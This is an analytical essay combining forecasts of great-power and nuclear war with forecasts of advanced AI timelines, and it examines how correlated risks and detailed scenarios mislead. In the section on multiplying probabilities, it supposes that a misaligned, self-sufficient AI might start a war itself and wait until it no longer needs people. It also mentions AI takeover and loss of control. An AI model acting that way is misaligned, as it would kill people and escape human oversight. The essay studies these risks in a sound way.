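It is hard to tell which forecasters to trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, and nuclear war is too rare to test anyone's judgement. In 2005, 79 security specialists gave a median estimate of 20 per cent for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but the median forecast had given that outcome an 80 per cent chance, so it tells us little about whether they were right.

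### Dates for advanced AI

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about AI that could outperform a professional in the top tenth at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of an earlier date than 2039 and a 25 per cent chance of a later one than 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply a chance of about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050.

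Other forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner. The forecasting group Sentinel puts superintelligence, a more demanding target, between 2028 and 2050, with a median of 2039. In the survey by Aylward and colleagues, 58 per cent of the strategists expected AI to match people at any cognitive task by 2036. FutureSearch (2026) tracks forecasts by individual researchers who define AGI roughly as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. These researchers revise their forecasts in response to news. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), only one forecaster moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

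The expert panel may be too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three well-known AI tests. In the April survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. This is a good reason to expect advanced AI earlier than 2050, but not to pick a particular date, because doing well on tests is easier than doing every professional's job.

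None of these dates is for self-sufficient AI, which would also have to do physical work.

### A combined estimate

At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one war in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. To estimate the chance of a post-war world with working advanced AI, one also needs a, the chance that AI is already advanced when the war comes, and u, the chance that enough of it survives in usable form. The simplest combination is

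[1 − (1 − h)ⁿ] × a × u

The yearly risks in this table come from the superforecasters' nuclear estimate, a figure close to the Metaculus one, and a pessimistic doubling of it. The values of a and u are illustrative.

| Yearly risk of war | War within ten years | AI is advanced, a | AI is usable, u | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 10% | 50% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 30% | 70% | 2% |
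| 2% | 18.3% | 60% | 90% | 9.9% |

The highest result is about 400 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from disagreement about war, because the ten-year chance of war differs nearly fortyfold between the top and bottom rows, while the chance that AI is advanced differs only sixfold. Better forecasts of war would therefore narrow the range more than better forecasts of AI.

Over a longer period, it matters whether war or advanced AI comes first. If the risk of war stays at the Metaculus rate and AI arrives on the expert panel's schedule, there is a 4 per cent chance that the first such war happens before 2050 but after advanced AI, and an 18 per cent chance that it happens before both. If Sentinel's range means a 10 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2028 and a 90 per cent chance by 2050, the figures are about 10 and 12 per cent. On both schedules, the first war is more likely to come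 before advanced AI than after it. Survivors could still build advanced AI afterwards, as in the interrupted race, so a count that included those cases would be much higher.

### Why multiplication misleads

These calculations assume that war and AI progress do not affect each other. If they do, the answer can change a lot. Suppose that over some period the chance of war is 10 per cent and the chance of advanced AI is 30 per cent. If they are independent, the chance of both is 3 per cent. If an AI race raises the chance of war to 20 per cent in the worlds where AI arrives, the chance of both is 6 per cent. If war halves the chance that AI arrives, the chance of both is 1.5 per cent. The overall chances of war and of AI can be the same in all three cases.

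Forecasters think AI raises the risk of a world war. Metaculus lists the approach of AGI among the factors that make one more likely. It also has questions from will_aldred (2024) and others about the world five years after AGI. In November 2025, 60 forecasters answering *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* put the chance at 8 per cent, down from 10 per cent a year earlier, when 36 had answered. If 8 per cent covers just those five years, the yearly risk is 1.7 per cent, about 1.5 times the yearly risk in the general forecast. This is weak evidence, because few people answered and the title doesn't make clear whether a war before AGI would count.

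Nuclear specialists and AI forecasters may also disagree about how AI might affect nuclear risk. In another of will_aldred's 2024 questions, Metaculus users gave a 30 per cent chance that nuclear deterrence would no longer hold five years after AGI. But when Williams and colleagues asked what would happen if missile submarines became easier to detect, the median participant did not change their forecast of nuclear catastrophe.

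Military AI could raise the risk of war well before AGI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues note in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) that American policy keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions, even as AI spreads into warning systems and decision support. In Brandt and Segal's survey, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, respondents thought that hasty decisions, cyberattacks and loss of control over autonomous weapons made great-power conflict more likely.

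The effect of war on AI is less clear. Brandt and Segal expect that an outright conflict between the United States and China would probably speed up AI development. But they asked survey respondents whether such a conflict would concentrate AI in fewer hands, and 53 per cent expected it would. A country can gain a larger share of AI while progress slows everywhere.

The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues gave an invasion of Taiwan a 25 per cent chance by 2030 and thought it would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. An invasion would also threaten the supply of new AI chips, so AI may arrive late in the worlds where the risk of war is highest.

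Some AI forecasts already exclude war. Sentinel's dates, for example, assume that no catastrophe happens and that neither governments nor developers slow AI down. Multiplying such a forecast by the chance of war applies a peacetime timeline to a world at war, which probably puts the arrival of advanced AI too early.

One survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered different speeds of AI progress. The median expert gave a 1 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progressed slowly, and a 5 per cent chance if it progressed rapidly. Those figures include AI takeovers and pandemics as well as wars, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from war. It would be useful to ask the same people how likely great-power war is in each case, and when they expect advanced AI with and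 without such a war.

### What the evidence can show

Most claims about a post-war world with AI depend on several kinds of evidence, each of which answers only part of the question.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Physical modelling | How much soot or voltage a given attack might produce | Which targets leaders would choose |
| Records of machines and strikes | How often chips fail when staff look after them, and what drones do to a data centre | How chips would last through years of cold, damp and neglect |
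| Historical recoveries | That societies have rebuilt after plagues and lost wars | Whether they could rebuild after a worldwide collapse |
| Formal models | What follows from a set of assumptions | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Exercises and simulated crises | Which decisions divide or confuse the players | How often such a crisis would happen |
| Written scenarios | What a story needs in order to work | How likely the story is |
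| Surveys and forecasts | What informed people believe, and how far they disagree | Whether they are right about events without precedent |

Researchers disagree even about the physical modelling. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, which estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, mostly through famine. A 2019 study by Reisner and colleagues predicted that nuclear fires would produce and spread less soot, making the effects less severe. If Reisner's team is right, a full nuclear exchange might leave far more working power stations, technicians and farms than the dark data centres case assumes.

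Historical evidence has a different weakness. Every recovery historians can study either had outside help or took place in a world where most people already farmed. A modern country would have neither advantage after a worldwide collapse.

Exercises have their own bias because someone has to write the crisis, as RAND did for Robot Insurgency. The players' responses are still informative, particularly when several groups make the same mistake. Forecasting provides probabilities, which exercises cannot. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) presents forecasting as a complement to models, scenarios and wargames, all of which have limitations.

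### The argument over detailed scenarios

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely, because one more thing has to happen. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance. People often find a detailed story more believable than a less detailed version of it, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. *AI 2027* gives dates, company names and numbers of robots, so readers may be more confident in its ending than the reasoning justifies.

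Experts seem to make a similar mistake. For Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 nuclear specialists, forecasters and other experts took part in workshops on imagined crises between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis could escalate to a nuclear attack on an American state by sixteen routes. In discussion, most participants stressed how uncertain escalation was. But their estimates implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that such an attack, if it happened, would come by the route they thought most likely. They also disagreed about which route that was, with between five and eight different favourites for each crisis.

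Estimating a scenario's probability step by step does not make the estimate reliable. In the Carnegie workshops, five steps with a 10 per cent chance each gave a one-in-100,000 chance of the final attack, while five steps at 1 per cent gave one in 10 billion. Estimates for one crisis with China differed by a factor of 10²⁰, which is too wide a range for an average to be useful.

Multiplying the probabilities of each step can also make an outcome look too unlikely. In the machine heirs case, self-sufficient, misaligned AI survives a collapse. Suppose there is a 22 per cent chance of a world war before 2050, a 10 per cent chance that it becomes a full exchange and causes collapse, a 5 per cent chance that AI is self-sufficient by then, and a 50 per cent chance that this AI is misaligned. The product is about one in 1,800. But a misaligned AI might start the war itself, and would have good reason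 to wait until it could manage without people. War, self-sufficiency and misalignment would then tend to occur together, so the true chance would be higher than the product.

An outcome can also be much more likely than any single story that leads to it. If a hundred mutually exclusive stories each had a 0.1 per cent chance and all ended in a victor's monopoly, together they would give a monopoly a 10 per cent chance. Showing that one of them is far-fetched would barely lower that figure.

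The better defence of scenarios is that they expose assumptions people did not know they were making. One participant in the workshop on North Korea thought the original dispute would stop mattering once anyone had used a nuclear weapon, and another thought it would matter more. That disagreement could easily have gone unnoticed in a general discussion of "nuclear risk". The Carnegie exercise also drew attention to a neglected danger. The participants' figures implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that, if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before the crisis had killed another hundred people.

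This kind of questioning is even more important for AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found that more than 100 national security practitioners could not agree on whether a loss of control over AI would be visible before it mattered. Anyone writing a scenario has to say who would notice the loss of control, what they would see and whether they could still act. A scenario is most useful when the writer changes one assumption at a time, such as letting the chip plants survive the same war, and then asks which later events no longer follow.
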